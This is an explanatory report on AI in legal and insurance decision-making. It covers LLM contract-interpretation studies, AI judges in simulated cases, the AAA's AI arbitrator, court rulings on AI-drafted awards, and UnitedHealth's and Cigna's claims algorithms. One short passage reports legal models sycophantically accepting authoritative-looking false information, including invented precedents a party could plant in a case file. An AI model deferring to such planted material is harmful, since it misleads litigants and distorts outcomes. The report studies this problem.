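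Newer models have partly overcome these problems. In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen and two of the same researchers collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the form of the question, but still did not match people's well.

### Predicting a hidden clause

Grimmelmann and his co-authors had argued that no experiment could prove such methods correct, because nobody has access to the true meaning of a legal text. Arbel and Hoffman responded in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) with a test in which a hidden contract clause supplies the correct answer. They took real signed contracts, hid one clause, and asked people and models to work out from the rest how that clause would settle a dispute.

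One contract was between a rapper and a booking agency. In the researchers' scenario, the rapper slips and injures himself, the show is cancelled, and the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Only 32 per cent of laypeople picked the right answer from four options, against more than 90 per cent for the leading models. Close reading helped a lot, because under another clause, which everyone could see, a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission.

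On three such contracts, 465 laypeople were right 55 per cent of the time and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59 per cent of the time. Six models released by early 2026 averaged 88 per cent, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100 per cent. On a further 119 contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026, the models scored 87 per cent. Most of those 119 contracts were too recent to have been in the training data of the two models with published cut-off dates.

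Some of the models' accuracy did not depend on reading the contract. They still scored 68 per cent on the first three contracts when the researchers gave them only the contract's title and the dispute. In another test with yes-or-no questions, they picked the winner 76 per cent of the time from the description of the dispute alone, and 82 per cent of the time when they also saw the contract. On disputes that were hard for other models, seeing the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent, which is no better than random guessing.

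The models relied heavily on what contracts usually contain. On the 119 recent contracts, they were correct about 94 per cent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual practice or legal default, and about 60 per cent when the clause reversed it. The five contracts that all six models got wrong had unusual terms, such as one letting a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. Arbel and Hoffman stress that 60 per cent is still higher than the score of any group of people they tested, but those people worked on three other contracts, on which the lawyers scored 59 per cent.

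Current models are good at supplying a term that most parties would have chosen, but much less reliable when the parties to a particular contract wanted something else. A hidden clause is also easier to recover than some real gaps are to fill, because the parties did agree on the clause. Arbel and Hoffman accept that if the parties left a point open because they could not agree, there is no shared intention to find.

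They want judges to keep deciding cases and giving reasons. Each side would offer a model's prediction as evidence, which the other side could challenge. They also suggest that parties name a model in the contract, which would stop each side from searching for a model that favors it after a dispute begins. Hall's proposal for prediction markets is similar.

### Models in the place of judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave models whole cases to decide. In *Judge AI*, they repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had heard a simulated appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in Yugoslavia. The case file varied in two ways. It described the defendant either as remorseful and later working for reconciliation, or as unrepentant and mocking the tribunal, and its precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The judges tended to favor the sympathetic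 defendant and gave precedent little weight. Law students and GPT-4o mostly followed precedent and gave little weight to how sympathetic the defendant was. Prompting GPT-4o to decide like a federal judge made no difference.

Because a war-crimes appeal is not typical of a judge's work, Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), uses an ordinary car accident. A passenger's pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life are valued at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law does not. The accident happened in one of these states, and both parties lived in the other. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

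In half the versions, the case is before a court in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, it is before a court in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived. They also varied which state was which and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, making eight versions. Sixty-one federal judges had decided one version each, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times.

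GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer, as the designers defined it, in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, applying it in 31 per cent of cases when the law called for it in 46 per cent. They resisted it most under the looser standard. In the two South Dakota versions that pointed to Kansas law, only 18 and 33 per cent of judges applied the cap.

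Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Older models ranged from 92 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the shared home state, whatever the court's own law required, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. If the researchers had tested only South Dakota cases, it would have scored as well as GPT-5.

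In these two cases, the best-performing models followed the law considerably more strictly than the human judges did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks, and some of them may have mixed up who lived where.

### Whether strictness is a merit

Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-5's strictness makes it a better or worse judge. Legal realists argue that judges depart from formal law for moral and practical reasons, and that these departures help the law develop and keep public support. On this view, a judge who finds a way around the damages cap is doing the job properly.

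Strictness looks like a merit under the Wyoming rule because the rule has one answer, both sides can work it out in advance, and a judge who dislikes the result is not the only person who can change it. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. Realists could take this as evidence that the reluctant judges had been right about the cap. But it also shows that a court with the authority to remove an unjust law can do so openly and for everyone, without trial judges quietly avoiding it in only some cases.

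The South Dakota result is less impressive than it seems. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer. One judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, which is a reasonable argument under a test about significant relationships. If both answers are defensible, some of the judges' "errors" were not errors. GPT-5's 100 identical decisions under that standard show that it is consistent, which litigants may welcome, but not that the question has only one correct answer.

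Applying the law strictly is also different from reading a contract literally. Neither experiment made a model choose between a contract's words and its purpose. The Restatement requires giving weight to purpose, so a model that followed it strictly would have to do so. Without that requirement, a model may favor the literal wording. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, found that laypeople tend to be formalists about contracts and that models reproduce this tendency.

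### Weaknesses that remain in 2026

Rewording a question now changes models' answers less than it used to. Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and told it directly to consider sympathy, but its decisions did not change. A more persistent problem is that models agree with each other on questions where people disagree.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar exam. Examiners and models agreed where the grading rules were clear. On a point the rules did not cover, the examiners split two to one between two reasonable readings. Twenty-two of the models ended up at or near the majority's reading, and none consistently adopted the other. The majority was only two people, so this is weak evidence about which reading is better, but it suggests that adding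 models to a panel may not bring out a reasonable minority view.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found similarly uniform answers to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers were broadly in line with people's but varied less and leaned towards governments and corporations. Most of the differences were modest. Even a small lean would matter in disputes between insurers and customers, because it would repeatedly favor the same side.

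The reasons models give are another weak point. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that their verdicts often did not depend on the authorities they cited. The leading commercial models may do better. If they don't, a losing party that shows a cited case is irrelevant may still not know why it lost.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that legal models tend to accept false information that looks authoritative, even when it conflicts with their existing knowledge. Larger models did this more, apparently because they were better at following instructions. A party that slips an invented precedent or an official-looking notice into the file could therefore gain more when the judge is a larger model.

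## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926 that administers private arbitrations, launched an AI system that reads both sides' documents and drafts an award, the binding decision that ends an arbitration. The system is meant for real disputes, whereas ChatGPT's answer about the trampoline did not affect Newsom's case and GPT-5 decided an imaginary car accident. According to the launch notice (AAA-ICDR, 2025), it was at first only for construction disputes between two parties, with no live witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first AI arbitrator from a major arbitral institution. That name is slightly misleading, because a human arbitrator reviews each draft and signs the award.

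### From filing to award

In a hypothetical dispute, a subcontractor wants $40,000 for extra drainage work. The contract requires the main contractor's "written approval" for extras, and the site manager approved the drainage work by text message. The main contractor says a text doesn't count.

The subcontractor files the claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the subcontractor gets the money back, and the case moves to ordinary AAA arbitration if the contract provides for that. If it agrees, the AI makes "a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalizes.

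The two sides take turns submitting arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else. Trade witnesses like those in the chicken case could give only written statements, and nobody could cross-examine them.

The AI summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties correct its mistakes. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI then writes a summary of the whole case with a timeline, and the parties can comment on that too. Suppose the contractor had paid for three earlier extras that its manager had approved by text. If the summary left out those payments, the subcontractor could point out the omission in its comments. A party that never responds loses this chance, since the case goes on without that party.

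The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. If either party objects on grounds such as bias, the rules as written require the association to appoint someone else.

After that, the parties see nothing until the award. The AI summarizes the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summaries. The AI then analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. If the AI gave the three earlier payments no weight and the arbitrator accepted this, the subcontractor would find out only from the signed award. It could then ask the arbitrator to correct a typing or arithmetic error, but not a misread clause.

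Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the AI drafted the award after the submission period, but the rules did not explicitly require it to wait for the parties' comments. The February 2026 version added that requirement and the words "revising as needed". Neither version specifies how the AI or the arbitrator should interpret an unclear contract. Whether a text message counts as "written approval" therefore depends on the law the parties cite, the arbitrator, and whatever patterns the AI has learned from past awards.

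### What the system learned from, and how the association tested it

QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, built the system with the association. In its September 2025 announcement, AAA-ICDR (2025) said it had trained the AI on more than 1,500 construction awards, refined it with examples labelled by experts, and given it a library of legal prompts. McKinsey says the association's lawyers annotated "more than a thousand" past cases, and McKinsey staff turned arbitrators' ways of assessing evidence and breaking down claims into prompts and agents. The two figures may refer to different things.

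"Trained" may be a loose word here. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions carefully engineered prompts and retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. Neither technique changes the language model itself. The announcement and McKinsey's account don't name that model. Its identity would be useful to know because Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports that different models, and even different versions of one model, reach systematically different outcomes in the same disputes.

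Past awards are a good guide to common disputes but less useful for a contract with an unusual term. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-clause test did badly on such contracts. Human arbitrators with long experience of standard contracts may have the same weakness, so a reviewer from the same trade won't necessarily correct the AI's mistakes.

Construction lawyers and arbitrators from the association's panel gave feedback during development. In AAA-ICDR's February 2026 slides, *Practical Exposure to AI*, its technology chief, Diana Didia, reported that the association had evaluated the system against completed cases before launch and was monitoring it through arbitrators' edits. The benchmark is "human parity – not theoretical perfection".

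That is a sensible standard, but it needs a figure for how often two arbitrators agree when they get the same file. If a system matches past awards in 80 cases out of 100, it does about as well as a second arbitrator would if arbitrators agree in 80, but clearly worse if they agree in 95. Didia's slides include neither the system's match rate nor the rate at which arbitrators agree. They also don't specify whether the completed cases in the test were separate from those used to build the system, and the test was too easy if they weren't.

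In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association added a Resolution Simulator, which one party can use alone to get a non-binding decision. The association says the simulator runs on the AI arbitrator, but insists that the two are separate tools. A simulated decision may well help people settle early, but a party could also run several versions of its brief through the simulator and file the one that did best.

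### Savings and missing figures

The association claims that its process is 20 to 25 per cent faster and at least 35 per cent cheaper. These figures are based on documents-only construction cases, according to a one-page summary from AAA-ICDR (2025). *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave them as results of "early testing" on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the service launched. The current page calls them "early results", and at the top it gives the cost saving as 35 to 45 per cent. The time saving hasn't changed, which suggests that it still comes from the testing.

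*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the association also said cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent and about twice the advertised saving. The estimate also assumes that people file early. If a contractor takes its full ten business days to agree and three full rounds of submissions follow, 40 business days, or eight weeks, pass before the parties have commented on anything.

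Some of the saving may not come from the AI, because a human arbitrator working alone could also follow a strict timetable for a fixed fee. To measure the AI's contribution, the association would have to compare the AI's cases with documents-only cases that human arbitrators decided under the same deadlines.

The rules, the launch notices, the FAQ and Didia's slides omit the more important figures: the number of cases decided, the test results, how often arbitrators changed a draft, and how often a change affected who won. A losing party would most want to know the last of these. The association also offers a technical overview and release notes, which a prospective user should check before agreeing to the process.

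In September 2025 the association promised to add industries, dispute types and larger claims during 2026, without naming them. By early December 2026 it had added commercial cases, still limited to two parties and documents only. Its page on the AI arbitrator does not list insurance disputes or payer–provider disputes, in which a health insurer and a hospital or doctor disagree about payment. The association therefore does not seem to have extended the AI arbitrator to those fields, although some of these disputes might qualify as commercial cases. Bloomberg reports that the association expects to cover consumer and employment disputes eventually. Consent would be a weaker safeguard in those disputes if companies put the AI process in standard contracts that customers and employees can't negotiate.

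### Whether the human arbitrator really decides

A busy arbitrator may sign whatever the AI drafts. According to an article on Mondaq, the safeguard depends on the arbitrator scrutinizing the underlying case. A fluent draft with citations makes that scrutiny feel less necessary. The $2,500 fee is also small. Even if all of it went to the arbitrator, it would buy about six hours at an illustrative $400 an hour. Part of the promised saving presumably comes from arbitrators spending less time on each case, so the association can't easily promise both large savings and a full second review.

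The association says the award is always the human arbitrator's. Arbitrators are specially trained to review AI analyses and are responsible for catching the AI's errors. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (American Arbitration Association, June 2026) calls the human role "central" and says that AI lacks the professional responsibility of a human neutral. In a video quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the association concedes that nobody would trust an AI arbitrator that produced an answer at the press of a button.

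An arbitrator who is responsible for errors isn't necessarily good at finding them, and faces few consequences for missing one because the rules exclude any liability. The workflow is a better safeguard, since an arbitrator who has to edit the issues before the AI analyzes them is more likely to notice a missing argument than one who receives only a finished award. In the drainage case, the arbitrator could ask at that stage whether the earlier payments matter.

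The association could presumably calculate from its monitoring the share of drafts that arbitrators change, but that figure would not settle the question. If arbitrators reverse the outcome in 2 per cent of cases, the drafts may have been wrong in 2 per cent and the arbitrators caught every error, or the drafts may have been wrong in 10 per cent and the arbitrators caught one error in five, leaving 8 per cent of the final awards wrong. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that frequent users track challenges to awards, along with time, fees and quality. Challenges are a poor measure of accuracy, though, because most wrong awards aren't worth challenging.

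The association could learn more from an experiment using old cases with two defensible outcomes. It would prepare two competent drafts for each case, one favouring the claimant and one favouring the respondent. All the arbitrators would get the same case file, but half would get the first draft and half the second. If 70 per cent of the first group found for the claimant and only 40 per cent of the second group did, the draft would have determined the winner in roughly 30 per cent of cases. If the two percentages were about equal, the arbitrators would be deciding for themselves. Drafts with a planted error, such as a misquoted clause or an invented precedent, would test whether arbitrators check the details. No published study appears to have done this with arbitrators.

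Until somebody does, some deference to the drafts seems likely, at least in close cases, though nobody knows how much. In a survey described in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. The regular users may have learned that it works or stopped checking it. People who already trusted AI were probably also more willing to use it.

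An easy improvement would be to have a second model draft the award independently and to warn the arbitrator when the two drafts differ, since disagreement between models was a useful sign of error in Kota's tests. Letting the parties see the draft would help more, because the losing side has the strongest reason to look for mistakes in it. It would also invite them to reargue the case, which would use up some of the time saved.

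### Challenging an award in the United States

A party that loses because of a bad draft has little chance of overturning the award in court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts can set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted, committed misconduct or was biased, but they generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg he doubted that a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to overturn an award. An award based on a plain misreading of "written approval" would probably stand too. The arbitrator's review of the draft is therefore more important than a trial judge's initial decision, which a higher court can correct.

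The parties' consent further narrows the grounds for challenging an award, since someone who agreed to a preliminary decision by AI would have little basis for objecting to one. The loser could still argue that the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted by skipping the review that the rules require. But the parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. They can request copies of case documents, except any that the association considers privileged or confidential, and the rules don't specify whether the AI's draft is available. Without the draft, it would be hard to prove that the arbitrator changed nothing.

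Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that the enforceability of an award made without a human arbitrator would be questionable, although the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first US case about an arbitrator's use of AI, a consumer asked a federal court in California to set aside an AAA award, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role to Artificial Intelligence". The case did not involve the association's AI tool. The arbitrator had ruled for Valve, a video game company, in early January 2025, 15 days after the final briefs, and LaPaglia went to court in April. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, LaPaglia said that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip. He also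 complained that the arbitrator had combined several claims without consent.

His best evidence was that the award contained facts that, he said, neither side had presented, such as a remark that the game platform Roblox had succeeded with "horror elements". His weakest evidence was that a law clerk had shown that paragraph of the award to ChatGPT, which replied that AI had probably written it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the arguments on both sides. Valve answered that the clerk's query was the only evidence of AI use, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

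The court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 because the dispute was worth less than the $75,000 needed for this kind of federal case. It did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered. ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph deserves very little weight. The complaint about facts from outside the record was fair whether a person or an AI wrote them, because human arbitrators also sometimes rely on points nobody argued.

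State legislators may act before the courts do. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton thinks a categorical state ban could conflict with the federal Act.

### Quebec, enforcement abroad and the EU

A Canadian court has addressed the question that the Californian court avoided. A provider of adult accommodation in Quebec claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority. Its contract required notice of any disagreement within 90 days, but it had waited nearly three years. The arbitrator upheld the deadline and dismissed the claim, but the main legal authorities he relied on did not exist. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) reports that Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside on 22 April 2026.

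Sheehan held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. The arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision by relying on invented authorities without checking them. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and said that a minor false citation would not necessarily invalidate an award. The deadline may well have been valid, so a new arbitrator could reach the same result with real authorities.

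The Quebec provision closely resembles Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitral awards. The article lets a court refuse to enforce an award if the procedure was not what the parties agreed. Most courts also require the defect to be substantial or to have affected the outcome. Parties who use the AAA's system agree to an AI draft, so the draft itself would not be a defect, but a failure to review it would be. This mostly concerns future versions of the system, because the association left cross-border features to them.

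Professional guidelines fill some gaps in the law. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, an international professional body based in London, has published a detailed guideline on how parties and tribunals may use AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). Such guidelines are not law, but parties can adopt them for their own case. The AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use.

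The EU's AI Act goes further and classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies in arbitration and other private dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system that drafts binding awards seems to qualify, while one that only schedules hearings does not. The Act can also cover an American provider if the system's output is used in the EU, though a dispute between two American builders would normally fall outside it.

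The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties include keeping logs, testing accuracy and designing the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable that person to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

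## AI in insurance claims

Unlike the American Arbitration Association, an insurer has a financial stake in the disputes it decides. It writes the policy, runs the system that decides the claim and pays from its own funds, so a mistaken denial saves it money. Insurers had this conflict of interest long before they had software, and it is one reason courts read an unclear policy against the company that wrote it, but that rule only helps people who get as far as a court. Software also spreads bias further than a single manager who leans towards denial, because a badly chosen setting affects every claim the program processes.

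Insurers use software for three jobs. It can predict how much care or money a claim should need, which is the subject of the best-known lawsuit. It can also check a claim against the policy's wording or a coverage rule. In parametric insurance, it pays a fixed sum automatically when a measurement, such as the length of a flight delay, reaches a set level.

### What nH Predict estimates

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private company provides Medicare benefits. Medicare is the federal health program mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other members sued UnitedHealth in November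 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for care. The program belongs to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth and compares a patient with similar past patients from a database of about six million. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the program's outputs, which include the likely length of stay in a nursing facility, the intensity of therapy, the patient's expected progress and where similar patients went afterwards.

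These forecasts describe what usually happens, but the plan covers what is medically necessary for one person. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, some may have needed 10 days and others 40. The forecast could also repeat old mistakes. If some past patients went home because their insurer stopped paying, the database includes short stays that had little to do with recovery.

The plaintiffs also allege that staff had to follow the program's estimates or risk losing their jobs. Potter cites internal documents, first reported by the news site STAT, in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days. The target probably applied to the average across many patients, since 1 per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If so, staff could let one patient stay longer than projected, but only if others left sooner.

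### A promise about who decides

UnitedHealthcare told members in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would decide whether their care was appropriate and covered, and the documents did not mention AI.

That sentence allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, for example, he would have had to evaluate whether the denials and the use of nH Predict were reasonable, and Medicare's rules already govern how plans make coverage decisions. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied covenant of good faith survived because he only had to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it had written.

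Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process, which none of them had done. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process so that no court could review them. At that stage, the judge had to take those allegations as true, and he found that further appeals would have been futile.

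The case is about whether elderly people lost care they needed, but it now depends on a promise in the policy documents about who makes decisions. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of those documents, so the accuracy of the forecasts does not determine whether they win. An insurer can avoid such claims in future by deleting the promise or adding that it may use software.

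The promise can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, UnitedHealth kept it if a physician made each denial, whatever influenced the physician. On the broad reading, UnitedHealth promised members a clinician's judgment about their own care, and a doctor who routinely approved a program's answer would not be providing it. The broad reading is better because the sentence goes on to describe what the decisions are based on, and because a member would hardly care whose name was on a denial that nobody had thought about. The broad reading still allows clinicians to consult a forecast, as they consult many other things.

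### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict has never made a coverage decision. According to its February 2026 memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) work with patients and facilities, and can approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The company describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps coordinators arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves a facility.

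It also defends the wider practice of reviewing care. Congress wanted private plans to control costs, and some denials are correct. For example, a patient who could get the same therapy at home does not qualify for a nursing facility under Medicare's rules.

In the memorandum, UnitedHealth admits that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs the facility, although it says they rely on their own clinical judgment for the final schedule. This admission matters more than the company suggests, because the forecast can affect who loses cover even if the physician who signs the denial never sees it. Suppose that two patients are equally frail, but the program forecasts a 15-day stay for one and a 30-day stay for the other. If their coordinators schedule reviews to match, the first patient faces a possible denial two weeks earlier. UnitedHealth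 would still have kept its promise on the narrow reading.

The plaintiffs have not proved that physicians followed the forecasts instead of deciding independently. It would be strong evidence that they did if denials cluster around the forecast discharge day, even among patients whose medical records point to longer stays.

### What the 90 per cent figure means

News stories often report that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' original *Class Action Complaint*, in which they also alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. BenefitsPRO (2023) explains that the 90 per cent figure is the share of denials that federal administrative law judges reversed when patients appealed to them. In their amended complaint, the plaintiffs put the reversal rate at over 90 per cent for denied claims and over 80 per cent for refusals of advance approval.

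UnitedHealth Group denies these figures. It adds in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the allegation about claim denials appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. If so, the denial figure covers insurers that never used nH Predict.

Even if the plaintiffs' figures are right, they are weak evidence about the typical denial. Of 10,000 patients denied, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody would re-examine the other 9,980 denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all of those were correct, to more than 99 per cent, if all were wrong.

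Patients with strong cases, or with relatives who can handle the paperwork, are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate probably overstates the error rate among everyone else. On the other hand, some of the sickest patients die or give up before they can appeal. An appeal can also succeed because a doctor has sent in a missing record, and the first decision may have been reasonable without it. The plaintiffs also argue that UnitedHealth pays late-stage claims to keep them out of court. If they are right, some of those payments are tactical rather than admissions of error, which weakens the plaintiffs' own figure.

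A high reversal rate still shows that the first review often fails in the cases that get a second one, and the number of reversals is a rough minimum for how many denials should not have stood. Potter reports that across the market in 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of those denials, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. That is roughly 300,000 reversals, or nearly one denial in ten. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed to estimate how many of those should not have stood.

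The low appeal rate also makes appeals a weak check on the insurer's conflict of interest. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses $10,000 of care, and patients with good claims appeal and win at the average rates. The insurer will pay, on average, about $960 (0.12 × 0.80 × $10,000) on the market-wide figures, or $18 on the plaintiffs' figures. Appeals alone therefore don't make wrongful denials unprofitable, though lawsuits, regulators and departing customers add to their cost.

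### Where the case stands

An *Order* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over records on how it paid, evaluated and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and identify the members of its internal AI review board. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* adds that UnitedHealth must name the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules, because the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, thought them irrelevant to the contract claims. The trial may therefore determine who made the coverage decisions without testing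 whether nH Predict's forecasts were accurate.

Elkins cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that nH Predict may have increased denials, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so any of the three could have caused the increase.

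The plaintiffs now argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the human review they had been promised. This theory does not require proof that a particular patient needed more care. UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. Elkins allowed it to add that defense on 1 September, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026), and told the parties to propose later dates for the remaining steps. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had set 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to proceed as a class and December 2027 for trial. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

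Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar suit over the same program. A federal judge in Kentucky let part of it proceed in August 2025, for much the same reason as Tunheim. According to Mealey's *Judge* (2025), the surviving claims largely concern whether the contract permits AI in claims review, rather than whether particular patients were entitled to benefits.

### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

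Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna accepts the procedure. It makes no forecasts. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors then rejected mismatched claims in batches. NFP (2025) cites the reported figures of more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

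A simple matching rule can be accurate, and a mismatch is sometimes a coding error. But the members who sued say their plans required a medical director to review questions of medical necessity. No one can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were approving the system's output without reviewing the claims. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". This argument seems weak, because a fixed procedure for sorting claims fits the ordinary meaning of the word, and the members are complaining about the lack of review by doctors.

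On 31 March 2025 a federal court in California allowed part of the case to continue. The claims for unpaid benefits failed because the members had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatments, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. Courthouse News reports that three of the six plaintiffs dropped out because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. The others can still argue that Cigna breached its duties in running their plans. As in the UnitedHealth case, it was easier to sue over the promise about who decides claims than over the promise to pay them. The *Minute Order* (2026) schedules written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action until February 2027.

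Members can challenge such systems only if they know about them, but a denial letter with a doctor's name on it looks the same whether the doctor spent 20 minutes on the file or one second.

### Language models and policy wording

nH Predict and PxDx do not read the policy. A language model can, and could in principle explain which exclusion applies and why. But in tests by Purushothama and colleagues, some models' answers about insurance cover depended heavily on how the question was worded. This is more worrying when an insurer uses a model than when a judge does. A judge who asks a chatbot about "landscaping" can try more than one wording, while an insurer settles on one in private and applies it to every claim. The insurer could introduce bias without intending to, for example by testing several prompts and keeping the one whose payouts looked most reasonable to its own staff.

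GPT-5's judgments were steadier but still matched ordinary people's poorly. This is a bigger problem in insurance than in most contracts because some courts protect what policyholders could reasonably have expected. A model could apply the same reading to every customer and still be wrong about what customers understood.

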